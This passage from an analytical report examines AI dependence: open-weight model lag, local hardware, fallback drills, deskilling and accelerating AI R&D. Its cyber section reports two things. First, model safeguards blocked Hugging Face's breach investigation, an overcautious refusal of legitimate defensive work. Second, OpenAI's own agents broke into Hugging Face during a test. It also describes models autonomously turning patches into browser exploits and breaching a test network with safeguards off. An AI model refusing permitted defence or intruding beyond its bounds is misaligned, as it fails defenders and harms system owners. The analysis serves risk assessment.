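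Gorbett and colleagues offer another test that doesn't require the buyer to know the right answers. The buyer writes pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this message needs a reply today" and "this message can wait until tomorrow", and asks each model about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, even if the buyer can't tell which statement is false. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the researchers' worst result, 37% of the statements that two models accepted were false, but the test could prove only 11% false. A bad result is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but a clean result is weak evidence that they are independent.

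The clinic should repeat its test whenever a provider updates a model, and include some messages with false information in it, such as an old note listing the wrong medication. If A and B both base their answers on the note, the clinic needs a check that doesn't use it.

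## Whether open and local models can take over

A second model that makes different mistakes is a poor backup if it can't do the work. For AI to disperse dependence, open-weight models have to be good enough to replace hosted ones, and organisations need hardware to run them on. Analysts usually judge how good open-weight models are by the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

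### Why estimates of the lag differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier version, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

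The lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. If a developer released a model every six months, and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would reach about 246 days just before the next release and average about 155 days, or five months. Figures from release day make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are for most of the year.

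Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the lag may have grown slightly.

Even four months may understate the lag, because closed models improve in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Under Raschka's rule, the lag is measured from the first closed model to match or exceed the open one, which here is Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag would be five months. But Kimi K2.6's score was slightly closer to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI also puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

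How well open models compare also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that another Artificial Analysis index put the model ahead of Fable 5.1 in October, by 55 to 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and 4–6 months on public ones.

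One likely reason is that developers can train models on public questions, either deliberately or because copies end up in the training data. Interconnects' newsletter essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese developers of open-weight models focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American developers of closed models do, and that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores. But private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a model through another company's service instead of the developer's own, and the model may perform worse there.

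The lag also varies by task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer ones, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer cybersecurity lag for the next version, GLM-5.3, and a similar lag on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

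| What was compared in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| General score, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day | 64 days |
| General score, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| General score, average from January to May | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A lag in months doesn't show how much ability a user would give up. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind, but it had not made a similar jump. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but that the strongest American closed models were still far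 ahead.

### Running a model on one's own hardware

Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but few people can run one at home. The main obstacle is memory. The space that the weights need is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes, so holding the parameters alone would take 44 of them. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on one card and leaves 18.5 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

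| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 32-gigabyte cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 a card, 44 cards would cost about $110,000, not counting the computers to hold them. A large hospital could afford that, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

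The design of many large models makes this harder. GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each piece of text. This greatly reduces calculation, but the computer still has to keep all the parameters in memory because any of them may be needed next. A data centre can share the cost of that memory among thousands of users, while a clinic would have to pay for all of it and leave it idle most of the day. The design therefore makes open-weight models cheap to rent but not much easier to run on one's own hardware.

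In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks.

Scores from 2026 are consistent with the upper part of that range. Epoch AI gives 145 points to Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights would need 17.5 gigabytes. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 the previous April, so the lag was at least ten months. The comparison is rough because Qwen's true score could plausibly be from 141 to 151, and rounding the weights to 4 bits might lower it.

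Osman (2026) reports in *The Desktop Frontier* that the first local models that worked well inside a coding agent, in mid-2025, needed at least four older gaming cards. A year later, a better model ran on one. Osman's company sells systems for running AI locally, and the talk gives no test results for several of its comparisons, but other users can easily check the fall in hardware requirements.

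Running GLM-5.2 still takes a powerful workstation or a server with eight professional cards. Osman predicts that a new, smaller model will match it on a single gaming card by late 2027. He cites a study of 51 open models, in which the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months, which fits the forecast. But the study used basic models and five standard tests, and the trend may not hold for agents that work through long tasks.

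The forecast also implies a longer lag than Epoch AI's estimate. In AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If a gaming card reached that level in late 2027, it would be about two years behind those models. Osman calls the forecast conservative, so the lag may be shorter. For demanding work, though, an organisation that plans to rely on one card should probably allow for a lag of one to two years rather than six months.

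### What falling prices change

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 per year.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary with the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI found factors of 9 to 900 a year across six benchmarks, but the fastest drops came in the latest year of its data and may not last.

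The progress that makes local models possible also weakens the financial case for them, because it makes hosted models cheaper. Suppose a small firm pays $1,000 a year to use a hosted model for a routine task, and keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do it. If the price falls tenfold a year and the firm's workload stays the same, it pays $100 in the second year and $10 in the third. The three-year total is $1,110, less than half the price of a $2,500 gaming card. For the card to pay for itself over three years, the first year's bill would have to be about $2,250, even ignoring electricity and maintenance. A small user would need another reason to buy the card, such as privacy or being able to work through an outage.

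### Fixed standards and moving rivals

Whether a lag of several months matters depends on how people judge the work. A summary of a consultation is good enough if it is accurate and complete, and that standard doesn't rise when OpenAI releases a better model. Once an open-weight model meets it, a clinic no longer needs a frontier model for that task. If the open-weight model also fits on one graphics card, the clinic can run it without a data centre for as long as the hardware lasts.

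A trading firm makes money by spotting mispriced shares before other firms do, so its model has to be good compared with theirs rather than meet a set standard. If open-weight models stay four months behind closed ones, the clinic waits four months, but a trading firm that uses open-weight models is always at a disadvantage. Falling prices don't help it either, since its rivals benefit from them too.

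The distinction also affects providers. Epoch AI argues that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability, because models that anyone can run soon catch up. The company has to keep improving its models or sell something else, such as better connections to customers' other software. Improving its models mainly helps it keep users who need to outperform a rival.

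Cyber defence is more complicated, because defenders need to keep up with their attackers, not necessarily with the frontier. A defender with a frontier model has a head start of several months over attackers using open-weight models, which AISI treats as time to prepare. But if the attackers have frontier models, a defender with an open-weight one is behind. Most defenders can't tell which attackers they will face, so they have good reason to want the best model available. An older model is still worth having in an emergency. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

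Some tasks that look routine involve an opponent who adapts. Screening payments for fraud requires the same yes-or-no decision each time, but criminals change their methods to avoid detection, so a model that caught 95% of fraud last year might catch much less this year if it isn't updated. Standards that seem fixed can also rise. If most hospitals start using models that detect dangerous combinations of medicines, a court might eventually expect every hospital to detect them.

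Interconnects predicts that closed models will dominate open-ended work, such as helping an office worker with a stream of new problems, while open models will spread in repetitive automation. An organisation can test a model thoroughly on a repetitive task and know that it is good enough, but it can't do that for problems nobody has thought of yet.

Many of a society's most critical functions, such as paying wages, taking emergency calls and processing medical claims, are repetitive and have fairly stable standards. The case for dispersal is strong for these functions, provided that someone installs a local model. It is weakest for cyber defence and military uses, which are also critical.

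### What users of downloaded models still share

A thousand organisations can each run their own model and still depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese. The best measure of how much this matters is what users would lose without the Chinese models. Raschka found that on 3 December the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, 84 days more than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese model had become unavailable that day, users would have lost about 12 weeks of progress. That would hurt a trading firm but hardly affect a clinic summarising notes. The loss could have been larger a week earlier, because Amazon released Ergo's weights only on 1 December.

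Open-weight models may also depend on the closed models they are meant to replace. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. A model trained this way could reproduce the mistakes of the model whose output it was trained on, so a company that keeps an open-weight backup for Claude should test whether the two fail on the same cases. If American companies blocked the practice, open-weight models might improve more slowly, though Interconnects doubts that this would determine how far they lag behind closed models.

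Most users also share a download site and a few programs for running models, so one faulty update could stop many local models at once. Users can protect themselves cheaply by keeping a copy of the weights and a working version of the software on a disk that automatic updates don't change.

### Could the supply of new models stop?

Developers of open-weight models can stop releasing them at any time, and some already withhold the weights of certain models. According to Epoch AI's list of models, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025. It has released the weights of smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, so it appears to sell access to its largest models and give away some of the rest. This approach suits someone with one gaming graphics card better than a company that wants the strongest model it can host.

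Computing power is a more immediate constraint. US export controls kept most advanced chips out of China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. In early November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe. On 16 November, the US government announced a rule intended to stop overseas data centres from renting advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, as Lim (2026) describes in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*.

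*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. By the earlier calculation, yearly releases would raise Moonshot's average lag from about five months to about eight if each new model still came out 64 days behind the frontier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure for Chinese models in its headline, up to nine months.

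The effect could be larger, because a developer with fewer chips might also produce worse models. It could be smaller if other developers released models in between. Either way, the forecast is for progress to slow but continue. The rule was only a few weeks old in early December.

Shortages had already affected these developers' hosted services. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because it lacked computing power. Lim describes how DeepSeek limited free users in November, including by cutting off long conversations. Once a model's weights are public, a company with chips elsewhere can offer the same model, so a shortage at the developer need not interrupt service for every user.

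Developers of open models could also run short of money. Interconnects predicts that Chinese developers of open-weight models will start having trouble raising funds, perhaps by the end of 2026, and that the effects on their models will be visible three to nine months later. It also predicts that American open-weight models will start regaining ground in early 2027, so users might move to other developers before the Chinese supply failed.

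Governments could also ban the models. Kimi K3 set off an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should prohibit Chinese open-weight models (Feng 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). According to Interconnects, such bans would be impossible to enforce, since another country could train a similar model and publish it. It does seem impossible to stop copies from circulating, but a hospital or bank would normally obey a ban, so it could still lose its fallback.

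Even if nobody released another open-weight model, the existing copies would keep working. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, but no developer could withdraw a model stored on someone else's computer. For a task with a fixed standard, the user could keep using the same model for years. Its knowledge would slowly go out of date, but the user could supply current information, such as this year's tax rates, with each request.

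But nobody can repair those copies remotely either. If a thousand clinics have downloaded a faulty model, each has to hear about the fault and install a new version. If 90% do so within a month, 100 clinics still have the old one. Someone at each clinic needs to know which version it runs, follow the developer's notices and test each replacement. A clinic with nobody to do this may be safer using a hosted model for everyday work and a local one for outages.

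### A fallback drill

An organisation can run a drill to find out whether a local model could adequately replace a hosted one. The drill starts with choosing one important function and deciding how long the organisation could go without it. For example, a hospital might use a hosted model to draft discharge letters, which list the medicines each patient should take, for both the patient and their doctors. The hospital needs about 50 letters an hour for eight hours, and none can wait more than four hours. The figures in this example are invented.

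The hospital then has to choose a model to test. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, explains that an overall ranking is a poor guide because a model that is best at programming may handle long customer conversations badly. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorted 452 public benchmarks by the work they measure and combined them into scores for 38 areas of banking. Similar scores for hospital work would help the hospital narrow its choice, but Hudson notes that public scores can't replace an organisation's own tests. Those tests are expensive, partly because each new supplier needs security and legal checks, so the hospital should try two or three models at most.

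Staff should set the minimum quality before the drill, because once the local model is running, they may be tempted to accept whatever it produces. Here they require at least 97% of drafts to list the right medicines.

For the drill, the hospital should disconnect its computers from the internet, not just switch off the hosted model. The local model may depend on an online login page, a licence check or a file that its software downloads each time it starts. If the fallback is an open-weight model on rented computers, staff should block only the usual provider.

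| | Hosted model | Local model | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted per hour | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Letters still waiting after eight hours | 0 | 80 | 280 |
| Time needed to clear them | None | 2 hours | Nearly 19 hours |
| Drafts with the right medicines | 99% | 95% | 99% |

Without any AI, the hospital would break its four-hour limit for new letters in less than two hours. The local model is fast enough but not accurate enough. It would list the wrong medicines in 16 of the 320 letters it drafted that day, compared with 4 of the hosted model's 400.

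The hospital could still use the local model if a pharmacist checked every draft. At three minutes each, 320 drafts would take 16 hours, or two pharmacists for the whole day. Managers can weigh that time and the price of the hardware against going a day without letters. They should also record what the local model couldn't do at all, such as reading scanned documents, and how long staff took to get it started.

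The hospital should repeat the drill when it changes the model, the software or the letters, and occasionally on a busy day. If several hospitals plan to rent from the same cloud company in an emergency, they should run the drill at the same time, because the company may not have enough spare computers for all of them at once.

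## How AI changes weak points that already exist

A hospital that passes its fallback drill still depends on many things that were weak points before it used AI. Its staff use the same web browser as millions of other people, its servers run a widely shared operating system, and perhaps only one doctor in the region can read a difficult scan. AI makes shared software easier to attack, but also easier to repair and cheaper to replace. It can fill in for an absent specialist, though people who rely on it may lose the ability to work without it.

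### Turning repairs into attacks

Repairing a security flaw shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a repair before the update containing it reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap, and exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did the work alone. Using only information available when each version came out, it built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

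Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI's total spending on Firefox, including preparation, exceeded $100,000, so $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the preparation is done. A similar effort against Google's Chrome, also costing around $100,000, failed. Epoch AI does not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

In an earlier test by Anthropic, a stronger model succeeded less often. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. But an attacker needs only one usable repair per release. If a release contains five repairs (an invented number) and each offers an 8 in 18 chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (10/18)⁵, or about 95%. Keeping code secret doesn't solve the problem, since Anthropic's model also built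 full attacks from 8 of 21 repairs to Windows, whose code is not public.

Software makers can respond by releasing updates sooner. Suppose a fix is public for seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it fixes, leaving users exposed for five days. Cutting the wait to three days would reduce their exposure to one day. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues want an even shorter interval. But faster releases leave less time for staged rollouts, which could have contained CrowdStrike's faulty update.

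Breaking into a whole company's network takes more steps than attacking one browser. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since broken into a much better protected network, where the institute had not deliberately left a way in. They succeeded in every completed run, without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

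The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An alert team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion within those five hours. The result is more relevant to organisations whose networks nobody monitors at night, provided that an attacker can get a comparable model without safeguards. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, so if that lag holds, one this capable could be downloadable by the middle of 2027.

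Evidence from real attacks is newer and less precise. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access, and said the attackers used no new weaknesses. So far, AI seems to be increasing the number of attacks on weak points that defenders already knew about.

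### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

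The cost of finding and repairing flaws has also become modest for software this important. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run in which its system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, and wrote a repair for each. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

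In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". To do so, programmers have to remove flaws faster than new code adds them. Epoch AI's experiment gives reason for caution. Five months after Mozilla's big round of repairs, its attacks succeeded against every version of Firefox it tried. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired in late October after Epoch AI reported it. Mozilla's work had probably made Firefox harder to attack, but a $1,000 attempt still succeeded.

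A repair also protects only the people who install it. Pixee (2026), a security vendor, describes a flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Searchlight Cyber found the flaw with about $25 of computing. WordPress released a repair on 17 July, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within 72 hours. A site that updates once a month waits an average of 15 days for a repair. If attacks begin on the third day, such sites are exposed for about 12 days on average, however quickly AI found the flaw.

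### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders early access to frontier models, so they can find flaws before attackers have similar tools. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits both programmes with doing a lot of good before open-weight models caught up. This approach works best for shared software. If one team at Mozilla has the right model, all of Firefox's roughly 200 million users benefit.

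It works less well for systems that only one organisation uses. Mozilla can't repair a hospital's own booking system or change a password that hospital staff published by mistake. The hospital has to look for these problems itself, and it may not be on anyone's list of selected defenders. Britain's government has done some of this work for its own departments. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which specialists used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws.

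Willison argues that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure their software. Safeguards can also obstruct defenders during an attack, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. When Hugging Face was breached in July, safeguards on the models it was using blocked its investigation, according to Pixee, so it turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI later disclosed that its own agents had broken in during a test.

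Defenders face another disadvantage even if they have the same models as attackers. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. If a hospital's agent crashes a server while installing a repair, the hospital causes the outage it was trying to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes the server can move on to another target.

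Developers of open-weight models can't restrict access after they publish the weights, so they have tried other methods. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is enough to repair some flaws, but the delay didn't prevent the attacks that Epoch AI built with the model that autumn.

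Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at cyberattacks by removing related material from its training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The table gives scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
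| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. They seem to have done little harm to ordinary programming, since the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's model, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless others do the same. The cuts probably also made Kimi less useful to defenders looking for flaws. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as not to arm hackers").

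### Replacing shared software

Some shared programs are hard to secure because of the language they were written in years ago. Changing the language means rewriting the program, which used to take too long for most projects to consider. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to do this for Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that people download over 22 million times a month. Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Rust's compiler rejects many of the resulting mistakes before the program can run.

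With one engineer supervising, Claude rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, using about $165,000 worth of computing at API prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but even if the engineers had needed only half that time, the saving would be large.

The Bun project relied on an unusually good set of tests, with more than a million checks. The tests were in a different language from Bun's code, so the team could run them unchanged on the new version. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the reasoning behind it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired.

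Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check. Zig runs such checks in every version of the program, but Rust removes this kind from the version that users receive, so the step was removed too. Neither the copies of Claude that reviewed the code nor the million checks caught this. It resembles the common misunderstandings in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although a reviewer from another company might have missed it too.

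The rewrite replaced one version of Bun with another, so it didn't make the world's software more varied. Bun's users are moving to the new version together. Claude Code switched to it in June, which put it on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). The new version is probably more reliable, but a fault in it would still reach all its users.

With AI, someone could now produce a substitute more quickly. If a company abandoned an important program, or a government banned it, a substitute within eleven days might be soon enough, but it would not help during an outage that lasts an afternoon. Few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's, and without such tests nobody would know whether the substitute worked.

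Cheap rewriting could also let organisations use different versions of the same program. Ten rewrites at Bun's price would cost $1.65 million, which a large industry could easily afford. If each version served a tenth of the users, an attack on one would reach a tenth as many people. But each would have to be maintained and checked for flaws separately, and an attacker could target the weakest.

It is not yet known whether versions written by the same model would fail independently. Pixee reports that the training company Secure Code Warrior found about 15 security flaws per AI-written program and concluded that the risk depended more on the framework (the ready-made code a program builds on) than on the model. If that holds more widely, asking a second model to write the backup would add less variety than building it on a different framework.

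Owners of a rewritten program may also need the model to maintain it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner while US export controls had made Fable, the model used for the rewrite, unavailable. Bun's team could have continued without Fable, because Sumner had kept the new code so close to the old that anyone who understood the old code could read the new. A company whose staff had never understood its code could not have maintained it without the model.

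### Expertise and lost skill

A model that fits on a laptop could give a remote clinic some of the knowledge of specialists it can't hire, and it would keep working if a storm cut the clinic off. The best evidence that AI helps in such places comes from hosted models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Staff who could use a tool based on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than staff who couldn't. That tool needed an internet connection, so a clinic could lose it in a storm along with its other outside help. A local model might do as well, but the study didn't test one.

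The same help can weaken the skills of the people who would have to take over if it failed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI on some examinations and not on others, depending on the date.

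| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After the centres introduced AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate when working without it was 6 percentage points lower than before, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the drop reflects lost skill, doctors would find adenomas in 224 of 1,000 patients during an AI outage, compared with 253 if the AI were working and 284 if the centres had never adopted it.

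But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table also shows that detection with AI was lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier, although the system is meant to raise it. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain this and part of the fall in detection without AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but only randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not could rule out such explanations.

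Randomized experiments do exist for people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers a task with unfamiliar programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems during practice, but once they lost access to it, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

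In these experiments people failed to gain a skill, whereas in the Polish study experts may have lost one. Failing to gain skills could matter more in the long run. If doctors work for 35 years and retire at a steady rate, about 29% of them will have trained in the last ten years. In 2036, a hospital that adopts AI now would still have many doctors who learned without it, but by 2061 it would have almost none. Nobody has used these tools for a whole career, so whether today's small effects would accumulate over one is conjecture.

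Regular practice without AI would probably preserve some skill and let a hospital measure what its staff can still do. To reliably detect a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations before adopting AI and another 820 afterwards. At ten a week, the second group alone would take more than a year and a half. A hospital that has already adopted AI without recording its earlier detection rate has no baseline for comparison.

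## What will push dependence either way

How badly an AI outage would hurt a hospital in 2036 depends partly on whether its staff can still work without AI and on how many suppliers the hospital could turn to. The number of suppliers will depend mainly on competition among developers and on what governments do.

### Will the leaders pull away?

AI developers increasingly use their own models for AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, a developer that is slightly ahead today could be far ahead in a few years, and customers who need the best models would have fewer developers to choose from.

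The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

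In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Compounding would favour whoever got there first, unless rivals could copy the results.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on copying. Suppose open-weight models trail the leader by three months, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, and it then doubles its pace for a year.

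| What the other developers do | Lag after a year | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their old pace | 7.5 months | 15 |
| Copy everything three months later | 3 months | 6 |

The open-weight lag in late 2026 looks more like the second row. On public scores, it was still about three months in early December. If the other developers had kept to their old pace, the lag should have more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the three-month figure comes from a different index than Epoch AI's. The table also shows why a steady lag in time can hide a growing gap in ability. Copiers who stay three months behind a faster leader end up twice as far behind in ability, which hurts users who have to outperform a rival.

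Copying could become harder if developers kept their best models to themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the acceleration in AI R&D is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and published estimates of how far rivals lag leave such models out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack but could use if they learned of them, for instance from employees who change jobs.

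METR's explanation for the speed-up has critics too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for those chips cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

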